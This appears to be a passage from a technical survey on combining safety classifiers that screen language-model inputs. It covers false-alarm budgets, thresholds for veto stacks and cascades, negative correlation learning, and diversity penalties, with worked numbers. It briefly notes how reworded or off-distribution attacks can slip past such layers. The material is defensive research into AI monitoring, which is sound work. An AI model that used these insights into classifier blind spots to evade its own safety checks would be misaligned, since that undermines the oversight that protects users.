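The stricter thresholds needed to limit false alarms can cancel the benefit of adding a layer. Suppose one layer misses 10% of harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the developer adds a second layer of equal quality while keeping the total false-alarm rate at or below 1%. The next table assumes that each layer's scores are normally distributed, with equal spread for harmful and harmless inputs. The last two columns give the joint miss rate at the new thresholds for two values of φ.

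| Share of one layer's false alarms that the other also raises | False-alarm rate of each layer | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate, φ = 0 | Joint miss rate, φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (independent) | 0.50% | 15.1% | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Half | 0.67% | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| All | 1% | 10% | 1.0% | 6.4% |

In the top row with φ = 0.6, the two-layer stack misses 10% of harmful inputs, the same share as the single layer. The second layer still catches some of the first one's misses, but the higher thresholds let just as many others through. If the two layers' false alarms coincide completely, the second layer adds none, so both can keep their old thresholds.

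A second layer with different misses but the same false alarms may be hard to find, because methods that make classifiers differ on harmful inputs often make them differ on harmless ones too. Alotaibi and Ahmed call a diverse member "the expensive kind" because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have accepted. Any comparison of diversity methods should measure joint miss rates at the same false-alarm rate for the whole stack.

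A weak layer can use up the budget particularly fast. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* works through an example with two independent identity tests that applies directly to safety layers. The strong layer misses 0.1% of harmful inputs and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while both rates are 1% for the weak layer. On 100,000 inputs of each kind, the strong layer alone makes 200 errors, while a veto stack of the two makes 1,100 (1 miss and 1,099 false alarms). Without changing the strong layer, the developer can bring the total below 200 only by raising the weak layer's threshold until it flags less than about 0.1% of harmless inputs.

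Counting errors this way treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For grave harms, a developer might accept 999 more false alarms to cut the misses from 100 to 1. But real traffic contains far more harmless inputs than harmful ones, so avoiding each miss would add many more false alarms than in the example.

A budget also holds only for the kind of traffic the developer measured it on. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts that a jailbreak benchmark's creators had written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 15% of another set of harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals. Ordinary users would send fewer of these borderline requests, but a stack that met its budget on general instructions could still block many legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

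### Choosing thresholds together

Giving each layer an equal share of the budget is rarely the best choice when one layer is better than the other. Researchers who combine biometric tests have worked out how to set the thresholds jointly. Tao and Veldhuis, in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics*, start from each classifier's ROC curve, which lists the false-alarm and detection rates available at every threshold. Write mᵢ(fᵢ) for the miss rate of layer i when its threshold gives it a false-alarm rate of fᵢ, and F for the total budget. If the layers err independently, the two problems are:

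- For a veto stack, minimise m₁(f₁) × m₂(f₂), subject to (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − F.
- For an escalation cascade, maximise (1 − m₁(f₁)) × (1 − m₂(f₂)), subject to f₁ × f₂ = F.

A computer can try every combination of measured thresholds and keep the best ones. To add a third layer, it can treat the first two as a single layer and repeat the search.

Take the layer that misses 10% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and add an independent one that misses 50% at the same rate. Under the same normal model, with a total budget of 1%, the veto stack's joint miss rate depends on how the developer divides the budget:

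| Strong layer's share of the budget | Weak layer's share | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 12.4% |

The stack works best when the weak layer gets about a fifth of the budget. If it gets four fifths, the stack is worse than the strong layer alone.

Tao and Veldhuis note that a jointly optimised pair is never worse than its better member at the same error rate, because the search can switch off a useless layer. In a veto stack, it raises that layer's threshold until the layer flags nothing. Switching off a layer in a cascade requires a threshold low enough that the layer flags everything, which leaves the decision to the other layer. The guarantee applies only to the data used for the search, and a pair could still do worse than its better member on new inputs.

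The formulas assume independence, which safety layers rarely have. Tao and Veldhuis found that thresholds chosen under this assumption were often close to the best ones even when the scores were dependent. These thresholds sometimes worked better than ones fitted to the joint distribution of the scores, probably because the more complex search overfits. But the joint miss rate that the formulas predict can still be far too low, so the developer has to measure it.

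When classifiers depend strongly on each other, even a veto can be the wrong rule. In one example by Barreno and colleagues, a second classifier flags 42.5% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones, which is slightly better than chance. Among the cases that the first classifier passes, however, it flags 33% of the positives and 37.5% of the negatives, which is worse than chance. Its vetoes would mostly add false alarms. Barreno and colleagues instead estimate how strongly each combination of verdicts indicates a positive case, then flag the strongest combinations until the budget runs out. The number of combinations doubles with each added classifier, so this works only for small stacks.

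The same reasoning applies when a developer considers making one layer more sensitive. The change improves the stack only if the layer catches more of the inputs that the others miss. Yang added rules about cloud services to a layer that matches text patterns, which lowered that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every group of three language-model judges already caught the additional inputs, so the stacks did not improve. Lowering a threshold can fail to improve a stack for the same reason.

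A long cascade needs a very high detection rate at every stage. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives an example with ten stages that each detect 95% of the target cases and wrongly flag 52% of the others. If the stages err independently, the cascade wrongly flags 0.14% of the non-target cases but detects only about 60% of the targets. For the cascade to detect 90% of the targets, each stage would have to detect about 99%.

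The first threshold in a cascade also determines how much compute it uses. In their earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the two thresholds separately. The first was low enough to send about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They set the second so that its classifier, if used alone, would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) offers a more formal method for safety cascades, which either optimises safety within a limit on calls to the more compute-intensive model or minimises those calls while guaranteeing a level of safety. The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, but attackers have every reason to send inputs that don't. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a similar method for filtering database records, guarantees accuracy only relative to the larger model's answers,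 so a safety cascade with that kind of guarantee could still let through everything the larger model misses.

Adjusting thresholds can therefore divide errors between layers that already differ, but it can't make them differ, because it doesn't change how each layer ranks the inputs. It also can't fix a layer that ranks inputs badly. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one safety benchmark for models that read images and tested them on other benchmarks. The chance that a probe scored a harmful input above a harmless one fell to between 48% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%. When the ranking is that poor, lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs mainly because it blocks more inputs of every kind.

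## Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in *Ensemble Learning via Negative Correlation* (1999), is one of the best-known ways to train several networks to differ without splitting the training data. All the networks train at the same time on the whole dataset, and each one's loss combines its squared error with a penalty for deviating from the group's mean output in the same direction as the others. Liu and Yao wanted the networks' errors to be negatively correlated, not just uncorrelated, so that the networks would specialise.

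### The penalty and its gradient

Suppose M networks score an input whose label y is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Write fᵢ for the output of network i and f̄ for the mean of all M outputs. The loss for network i is

½(fᵢ − y)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄) × (sum of fⱼ − f̄ over the other networks)

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the sum over the other networks equals −(fᵢ − f̄), and the whole penalty is −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². In other words, a network lowers its loss by moving away from the mean.

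The reason for rewarding this is an identity called the ambiguity decomposition:

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the networks' mean output equals their average squared error minus the variance of their outputs. For example, if two networks give a harmful input 0.9 and 0.3 when the target is 1, their average squared error is 0.25 and their variance is 0.09, so the squared error of the mean is 0.16. Increasing the variance without increasing the average squared error therefore makes the mean more accurate.

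Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to fᵢ. Liu and Yao treated f̄ as a constant, which gives

(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄) = (1 − λ)(fᵢ − y) + λ(f̄ − y)

The right-hand side mixes the network's own error with the error of the mean. At λ = 0, each network is trained only on its own error, which is ordinary independent training and gives the seed baseline. At λ = 1, every network gets the same gradient, f̄ − y. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient for one large network whose output is f̄, so the members no longer function as separate classifiers.

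Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, found a mistake in this derivation. It treats f̄ as a constant but also assumes that the deviations around f̄ add up to zero, which is true only if f̄ is the actual mean and so changes with fᵢ. When f̄ is allowed to change, a penalty of −γ(fᵢ − f̄)² gives the gradient (fᵢ − y) − 2γ(1 − 1/M)(fᵢ − f̄). This has the same form as before, with λ = 2γ(1 − 1/M), so the mistake affects the meaning of the coefficient but not the algorithm. With two networks, λ and γ are equal.

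Brown and colleagues also proved that λ must stay below M/(M − 1) for M networks with a linear output layer. Above that value the loss has no minimum, and the weights grow without limit. The bound is 2 for two networks and 1.11 for ten, but in their experiments λ = 1 was usually the practical limit. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* that the joint loss has no lower limit for any λ above 1, for cross-entropy as well as squared error.

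The dividing line is λ = 1 because the difference between two networks' gradients, (1 − λ)(fᵢ − fⱼ), changes sign there. If each output follows its own gradient, every step pushes the outputs further apart when λ is above 1 and brings them closer together when it is below 1, though more slowly than independent training would. At the settings that work, the method therefore weakens the networks' tendency to agree on a training example rather than driving them apart.

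### One training step

The table shows the gradients for two networks on a harmful input (y = 1). A negative gradient means that training raises the output.

| Outputs | Gradients without the penalty | Gradients at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | −0.10 and −0.70 | −0.25 and −0.55 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.70 and −0.70 | −0.70 and −0.70 |

In the first row the mean is 0.6, so the first network's gradient is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.25, and the second network's is 0.5 × (−0.7) + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.55. The total correction is the same as without the penalty, but part of it has moved from the network that misclassifies the input to the one that already classifies it correctly. The networks specialise because the second network can then use more of its capacity on other inputs.

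In the second row, both networks miss the input. Both outputs equal the mean, so the penalty contributes nothing and the gradients are the same as in independent training. This is a serious weakness for a veto stack. The method can reduce joint misses only indirectly, if one network uses capacity it has saved on other inputs to learn the ones that both miss.

An older penalty, which Brown and colleagues trace to a 1996 method by Rosen, doesn't have this weakness. Rosen trained networks one after another and penalised the product of their errors. For the second of two networks, the penalty is λ(f₁ − y)(f₂ − y), and the gradient of the full loss is (f₂ − y) + λ(f₁ − y). If the second network outputs 0.3 on a harmful input (y = 1) and λ is 0.5, the gradient is −0.75 when the first network outputs 0.9, but −1.05 when the first also outputs 0.3. The second network therefore learns most from the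 inputs that the first one misses. If outputs stay between 0 and 1, the product on a harmful input is (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), which is close to 1 only when both networks miss it. Liu and Yao tried a similar penalty in 1997, along with a version that replaces the label with the mean. Most later work uses the version with the mean, which lacks this property.

### Why it suits an average better than a safety stack

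Negative correlation learning is poorly suited to a stack of safety classifiers for three reasons. It improves the average of the networks' outputs, not a system in which any one classifier can veto. It also assumes squared error, and its penalty fades once the networks fit their training data.

At λ = 1, the loss depends only on the mean. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 on a harmful input have the same loss as outputs of 0.6 and 0.6, but a veto stack with both thresholds at 0.7 catches the input in the first case and misses it in the second. On a harmless input, scores of 0.8 and 0 average 0.4, so a system that averages would let the input through at the same threshold, while the veto stack would wrongly block it. The method was later revived in deep networks that predict quantities, where averaging is the natural way to combine outputs. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning*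 (2019) attributes its benefit there to individual errors that cancel in the mean, which does not happen with a veto.

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does, and the identity above doesn't hold for it in that form. Even with squared error, the penalty measures how much the layers' scores differ, not whether the layers miss different inputs. With thresholds at 0.5, two layers that score a harmful input 0.1 and 0.4 both miss it, and two that score it 0.6 and 0.9 both catch it, yet the penalty rewards both pairs equally. Eastwood and Gabrys, in *Lambda as a Complexity Control in Negative Correlation Learning*, found a gap between squared error and classification error on real classification tasks. On one of their four datasets, enlarging the networks from 40 to 60 hidden units sharply reduced the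 squared error but hardly changed the share of wrong decisions.

The fading penalty is probably the greatest obstacle for large models. The gradients above are what results from minimising

(1 − λ) × average squared error of the networks + λ × squared error of the mean

For any λ below 1, this loss reaches zero when every network reproduces every training label. The outputs are then identical on the training data, and the penalty no longer influences how the networks treat a new kind of attack. A large network can often come close to this perfect fit, but a small one has to leave some errors, and the penalty can affect which ones.

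Experiments by Brown and colleagues fit this account. They trained groups of small networks, with 2 to 12 hidden units each, on three regression problems. The penalty's benefit over independent training generally grew with the number of networks and shrank as each network became more complex. On a pharmaceutical dataset, 12 networks with six hidden units each had a squared error of 0.587 with the penalty and 0.769 without it, a reduction of about 24%. But on Boston house prices, two older ensemble methods, bagging and boosting, did significantly better.

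Eastwood and Gabrys found a similar pattern on a synthetic classification task, where the strongest penalty worked best for networks with five hidden units and no penalty worked best for large enough networks. Their other results were less consistent, with the best setting overall using the strongest penalty on two medical datasets and no penalty on another synthetic one. They identified the best settings by test error, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

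Although the method works best with small networks, its penalty achieves nothing for linear probes that read the same activations at any λ below 1. The mean of several linear probes is itself a linear probe, so neither part of the objective can fall below the error of the best single probe. Both parts reach that error when every probe is a copy of the best one. The method needs probes complex enough that their mean can compute something no single probe can.

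One way around the fading penalty is to apply it to unlabelled inputs. The penalty −λ(fᵢ − f̄)² contains no label, so it can reward networks for differing on inputs they haven't learned to fit. *Semisupervised Negative Correlation Learning* (Chen, Jiang and Yao, 2019) reports that adding the term for unlabelled data improves performance when labels are scarce. Operators of language models have plenty of unlabelled traffic, but nearly all of it is harmless. Rewarding the layers of a veto stack for disagreeing about harmless traffic would tend to produce false alarms, so the unlabelled inputs would have to come from a source rich in suspected attacks.

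### Adapting it to classification

The earliest applications to classification kept the squared error. *Negatively Correlated Neural Networks for Classification* (1999) reported good results on two real-world problems. Later researchers looked for penalties better suited to class labels.

AdaBoost.NC trains classifiers one after another and applies the penalty through the weights of the training examples, based on which classifiers label each example correctly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, object that recording only whether each prediction is correct discards most of the information in a network's probabilities. When they compared methods on the CIFAR-100 image dataset with a limited training budget, AdaBoost.NC produced the most varied networks but also those with the largest systematic errors.

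Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' own method also trains the networks in sequence, with a loss that rewards each new network for giving different probabilities from the ensemble so far. It then increases the weight of each training example that the newest network gets wrong, and the increase is larger when that network's output is closer to the earlier ensemble's. This is closer to what a veto stack needs, because the extra weight goes to mistakes that the networks share. But they designed the method to improve the accuracy of a weighted average, and a gain in that accuracy doesn't measure how many joint misses remain.

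Cross-entropy has its own version of the ambiguity decomposition. The cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average cross-entropy of the members minus a diversity term, which for a given input is the average of log(p̄ / pᵢ). Here pᵢ is the probability that classifier i gives to the correct class and p̄ is the mean of these probabilities.

The effect on training is similar to the squared-error version's but can be much stronger. Jeffares and colleagues derive the gradients for fully joint training (λ = 1). Suppose one classifier gives a harmful input a 90% probability of being harmful and the other gives it 1%. Under their formulas, joint training corrects the second classifier about 45 times less than independent training would, because the first already gives the input a high probability. If both give it 1%, joint and independent training make the same correction.

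For a veto stack, leaving an input to one classifier does no harm as long as that classifier keeps catching it. But each layer's own miss rate rises. The classifiers also end up dividing the inputs between them, so if an attacker finds a variant that the first one misses, the second may not provide the backup the developer wanted.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, built a method on this decomposition with an adjustable λ. To save compute, they had eight classifiers share one large network and differ only at the end, where each uses a separate part of the final features. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the method reached 79.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.39% for a single network and 78.56% for the best rival ensemble method. On the easier CIFAR-10, it improved on a single network by only a quarter of a percentage point.

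Those gains are small, and it is doubtful that safety layers should copy this design, because the eight classifiers share part of their network. If the shared part fails to represent what makes a disguised request harmful, none of the classifiers can recover that information.

### Overfitting noisy labels

Moving λ towards 1 also brings the problems of training one large network. Chen and Yao (2009), in *Regularized Negative Correlation Learning for Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that at λ = 1 the method trains the whole ensemble as a single machine that minimises squared error, with no regularisation to discourage needlessly complex solutions. The ensemble therefore tends to fit the noise in its training data. They also showed that choosing λ by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out data, doesn't solve this problem.

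Brown and colleagues had been more hopeful, suggesting that the method might suit noisy data particularly well because a developer can adjust λ to control how closely the ensemble fits. They based this hypothesis on good results with one noisy synthetic dataset, whereas Chen and Yao analysed the overfitting directly. Chen and Yao's remedy adds a regularisation term for the whole ensemble and sets its strength by Bayesian inference. It outperformed the original method, especially on data with substantial noise.

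Safety datasets contain mislabelled examples, so classifiers can overfit to noise too. Independently trained networks may fit different accidental label errors, but an ensemble trained as one machine can use some of its combined capacity to fit them. Regularisation can limit this overfitting, but it can't correct consistently wrong labels.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues examined why training an ensemble directly on its joint loss works badly in deep learning, even though the joint loss is what the developer wants to reduce. They trained ensembles on ImageNet and averaged the members' probabilities. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Joint training was 4 to 14 percentage points worse for all eight architectures they tried.

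They attribute this to an effect they call learner collusion, in which the networks' outputs shift in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the mean. For example, two identical networks that output 0.6 can shift to 0.9 and 0.3. The mean is still 0.6 and the measured diversity has risen from zero to 0.09, but neither network has learned anything the other lacks.

If the shifts are the same for every input, the two networks are equivalent to one score with two thresholds, so the less sensitive network is redundant in a veto stack.

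Jeffares and colleagues tested for this on four regression datasets while raising λ from 0 to 1:

- The diversity stayed fairly low for most values of λ but rose steeply near 1, often to well above the squared error of the mean.
- Subtracting each network's constant offset, which leaves the mean unchanged, typically removed about half of the diversity at λ = 1.
- Removing some of the networks at random after training raised the error sharply near λ = 1 but had little effect at lower values.

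The rise is steep because, for squared error, training with the penalty is equivalent to training each network independently on a shifted target, and the shift grows without limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.75 the shift equals the error of the mean, so if the mean is 0.6 on a harmful input, each network trains towards 1.4 instead of 1. At λ = 0.99 the shift is nine times the error of the mean.

The third test gives reason for caution about using the members as separate safety layers. Near λ = 1, each network depends on the others to offset its errors, but a veto applies each network's verdict separately, so those errors are not offset. Replacing or retraining one layer would also upset the balance among the rest.

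Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent this artificial diversity by leaving out a random subset of the networks at each training step, so that no network could rely on particular partners. The artificial diversity fell, but the ensemble was no more accurate, because each network trained on fewer examples and became weaker, as happens when the training data is split.

Their results are less discouraging for moderate values of λ. Collusion typically appeared only when λ was near 1, and ensembles of small convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at intermediate values. A developer who wants to try the method on safety classifiers should therefore start with a weak penalty and check each layer's miss rate separately.

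### A test in language modelling

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on language models. Yunis trained the models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, then measured how well ensembles of them predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but very different topics. The experiment tests whether diversity helps on unfamiliar inputs, which is where diversity matters most for safety classifiers.

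Because joint training tends to fail, Yunis trained the models one after another. At each step, the procedure picked one of the earlier models at random and rewarded the new model for differing from the average of the two. Yunis measured the difference in three ways: the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the squared difference between the probabilities, and the difference on the correct next token (a word or part of a word) alone.

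Two further methods kept the ordinary loss but gave some tokens extra weight. One upweighted tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly, and the other upweighted those on which an earlier model had been uncertain. Each had a graded version and one that raised the weight of only the highest-ranked tokens in a sequence. The table gives cross-entropy on the Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

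| How the models differ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Random initialisation only | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Penalty on Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Penalty on squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Penalty on the correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| Extra weight on badly predicted tokens, graded | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| Extra weight on badly predicted tokens, highest-ranked only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| Extra weight on uncertain tokens, graded | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
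| Extra weight on uncertain tokens, highest-ranked only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

Yunis found no significant improvement over random ensembles with any of these methods. Changing how much each model contributed to the average didn't help either. The figures are each method's best after tuning, so a poor choice of penalty strength is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

Yunis suggests that a model that spreads its probability over thousands of possible tokens can satisfy the penalty in useless ways, such as by moving probability between wrong answers. This applies less to a safety classifier, which usually gives a single probability of harm. Yunis also objects that the penalty rewards disagreement even where the existing models are right, and this objection applies fully to safety classifiers. In a veto stack, such disagreement catches nothing new and can add false alarms.

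The experiment measured the quality of the models' averaged output, so it could have missed a modest change in which tokens the models got wrong together. For safety classifiers, the direct test would be to train one pair with the penalty and another with only different seeds, then compare their joint miss rates at the same total false-alarm rate.

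## Other penalties that reward disagreement during training

A diversity penalty is a term in the training loss that rewards classifiers for differing from one another. Negative correlation learning uses a penalty that compares the classifiers' scores on labelled examples. Other penalties compare their output probabilities, their internal representations, how their scores respond to small changes in the input, or their predictions on unlabelled inputs. Each classifier can still learn from the whole labelled dataset, but how much the reward for disagreeing conflicts with learning the labels depends on the method.

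### Output probabilities

Write pᵢ for the probability that classifier i gives to the correct label of an example, and p̄ for the mean of these probabilities. Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa (2021), in *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles*, measure diversity by the variance of the probabilities, scaled by the largest of them:

diversity = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² / (2 × (largest pᵢ)²)

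They prove that the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction is at most the members' average cross-entropy minus the mean of this term over all inputs. More variance lowers this upper bound unless the members' average cross-entropy rises by at least as much as the mean of the term.

Another common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Yunis also tried on language models. It doesn't use the label:

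diversity = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

The entropy of a two-class classifier's prediction, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), measures how uncertain the prediction is. The divergence is largest when the classifiers are all confident but contradict one another. As in negative correlation learning, neither measure pushes two classifiers to disagree when both give a harmful input the same low score.

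### Harm to large networks and benefit to small ones

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of these penalties in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using the variance penalty, two versions of the Jensen–Shannon penalty and the cross-entropy diversity term described earlier. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of four networks with the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. The researchers also reversed the penalties, which made the networks more alike.

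| Networks | Penalty | Ensembles | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Encourages diversity | 86 | Better in 73% |
| Large | Encourages diversity | 134 | Worse in 61%, no significant change in 29% |
| Small | Discourages diversity | 82 | Worse in 56%, unchanged in 40%, better in 4% |
| Large | Discourages diversity | 149 | Similar or better in 74% |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy without a penalty, 71.10% with a moderate penalty rewarding disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. A weak penalty against diversity gave 71.37%. Even the large networks in this study are far smaller than language models, so if the pattern holds at larger sizes, penalties that reward disagreement would harm language-model classifiers too.

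Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the penalties disturbing correct predictions. A penalty can't target only the networks' errors, because that would require knowing where they are. An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the penalised networks differed most. If every network already gives the correct class a probability of 99%, they can differ only if at least one becomes less confident, which makes the average prediction worse.

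Large networks make more predictions of this kind than small ones, so small networks have more errors that diversity can correct. Two further results fit the explanation. Large networks that predict quantities did benefit from diversity, since one network's prediction can be too high where another's is too low. The penalties also did less harm to networks trained with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

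The pattern was the same on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes. The new images closely resemble the old ones, so this result is little evidence of how penalised classifiers would handle a new kind of attack.

In a second study, Abe and colleagues looked at diversity that doesn't make the individual networks worse. From a pool of 304 independently trained networks, they formed 1,477 mixed-architecture ensembles of four networks with similar performance, and 25 ensembles whose members shared one architecture. When the members had the same average quality, the mixed ensembles were slightly better. But the best ensembles had the strongest members, even though strong networks made nearly identical predictions.

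Random forests, which combine many decision trees, showed the opposite pattern, with the most diverse forest performing best. As Abe and colleagues made ResNets wider or deeper, diversity rose and then fell, but the ensembles kept improving. This evidence suggests that adding a stronger second classifier would help more than adding a more unusual one, at least if the system averages the classifiers' scores.

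### Whether accuracy is the right test for rare harm

When harmful inputs are rare, average accuracy barely reflects how well a safety stack catches them. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, halving the joint miss rate from 6% to 3% raises overall accuracy by only 0.003 percentage points. A penalty could therefore lower accuracy and still make a veto stack much better at catching harm.

The explanation by Abe and colleagues also applies differently to a veto stack. If a penalty makes one layer less confident about a harmful input, the stack still blocks it as long as the other layer flags it. But if a penalty makes one layer flag a harmless input, the stack blocks that input.

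The objection to accuracy is right about harmful inputs, but it doesn't justify the penalties. The layers already correctly classify most traffic as harmless, so changing those predictions can quickly use up the false-alarm budget.

The more a penalty lowers the error correlation φ, the more it can weaken the individual layers and still improve the stack. For example, if two layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs and φ is 0.6, both miss the same 6.4% of inputs. If a penalty lowers φ to 0.53, the stack improves only if each layer's miss rate stays below about 11%, with thresholds set to keep the stack's false-alarm rate the same.

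### Internal representations

A penalty can also act inside the networks, where they have more freedom to differ than at the output. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, first train one network normally. They then train a second one with the loss

cross-entropy + λ × S(z, ẑ)

Here z is the second network's activations at a chosen layer, ẑ is a linear prediction of z from the first network's activations at the same layer, and S measures how well the prediction fits. The second network learns to reduce S while the linear map keeps learning to increase it. The second network therefore has to represent the input in a way that no linear map can predict from the first network's activations.

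In experiments with ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, the penalty made the representations at intermediate layers almost completely dissimilar, but the networks still made many of the same errors. Wald and colleagues measured this overlap with Cohen's kappa, which equals φ over all inputs when two classifiers have the same error rate. For two networks, kappa fell from 0.52 with different seeds to 0.44–0.46 with the penalty, depending on the layer. In the best case, the pair's accuracy rose from 95.44% to 95.75%, while the second network's own accuracy hardly changed.

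These figures imply that the share of images both networks got wrong fell from about 2.9% to 2.5%. For two safety layers that each miss 10%, the same change in φ would lower the joint miss rate from 5.7% to 5.0%. The improvement over the seed baseline is real but small for such a large change inside the network. It shrank further in larger ensembles. With five networks, kappa fell from 0.52 to between 0.47 and 0.49.

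Of the experiments on these penalties, this one comes closest to measuring what matters for a stack, because kappa describes how far the errors coincide. But kappa doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The main results for the other penalties are accuracies, rankings of cases or counts of distinct predictions, which don't determine the joint miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The method requires a classifier that can change its own representations. A probe can't do this at the layer it reads, because its inputs are activations the protected model has already computed.

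### Input gradients

The gradient of a classifier's score with respect to its input is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, reward classifiers for having gradients at right angles to each other. Their penalty for two classifiers f and g is

λ × average of cos²(angle between ∇f and ∇g)

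When the angle is 90 degrees, the small input change that most affects one classifier's score barely changes the other's. Ross and colleagues show that the two scores then respond independently to small random changes in the input. Classifiers can meet this condition while agreeing on every training example, so the penalty conflicts less with the labels than an output penalty does.

They tested it with small networks on five tabular datasets. In the harder test, the networks trained on the half of the data closest to the centre and classified the rest. The table compares ensembles trained with different seeds with ensembles trained with the penalty. AUC is the chance that the ensemble ranks a positive case above a negative one. The last two columns give the correlation between members' errors on held-out data.

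| Dataset | AUC, seeds | AUC, penalty | Error correlation, seeds | Error correlation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

These are large falls in correlation, and no ensemble became worse at ranking. The penalty also achieved lower correlations than bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data and gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. On these datasets, then, the penalty produced more diverse errors than bagging did, even though it used all the data for every network. When Ross and colleagues split the data at random instead, the penalty still lowered the correlation on most datasets, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on Electricity.

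This may not carry over well to language. Text can't be changed by small continuous amounts, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to the numerical vectors that represent the words. An attacker who rewrites a whole request also moves it much further than the small changes the penalty covers.

For linear probes, the gradient is the vector of weights, so the penalty makes the two weight vectors perpendicular. Unlike negative correlation learning, it can make two linear probes differ. But probes with different weights can still make the same errors. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights and identical scores. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves a related result, that a classifier relying on entirely separate underlying factors does not necessarily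 minimise a gradient penalty.

### Predictions on unlabelled inputs

Suppose that every harmful request in a training set contains an alarming word and asks for practical instructions, while the harmless requests do neither. A classifier can fit the labels perfectly by learning either cue, but only one that learned to detect requests for instructions would flag a dangerous request worded to avoid alarming terms. Training networks with different seeds usually doesn't produce both kinds of classifier, because the networks all tend to learn whichever cue is simpler.

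Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that no amount of labelled data from the same source can settle the choice between classifiers that all fit that source well. Classifiers that are nearly perfect on the source must give nearly identical predictions there, so a penalty on their outputs for labelled examples can make them differ only by making at least one of them fit worse. Penalties on gradients or representations can change how classifiers treat new inputs, but they don't control which inputs the classifiers disagree on. A penalty on outputs for unlabelled inputs acts directly on the cases that the labels leave open.

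Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first classifier normally. The second learns from the same labelled data, with an extra loss on each unlabelled input:

−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of harm that the two classifiers assign. If their decisions were independent draws with these probabilities, the expression inside the logarithm would be the chance that they disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple case where two cues, such as colour and shape, predict the label equally well. If the first classifier uses colour, and the unlabelled inputs contain all the colour-shape combinations missing from the training data, the second will use shape alone.

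Their most practical test was detecting cancer in tissue images from different hospitals. Ordinary training gave 80.3% accuracy on images from a new hospital. The better of the two classifiers reached 93.1% when training also used unlabelled images from that hospital, and 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from yet another hospital. Averaging the two classifiers gave 91.9% and 85.9%, respectively. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the gains were below one percentage point.

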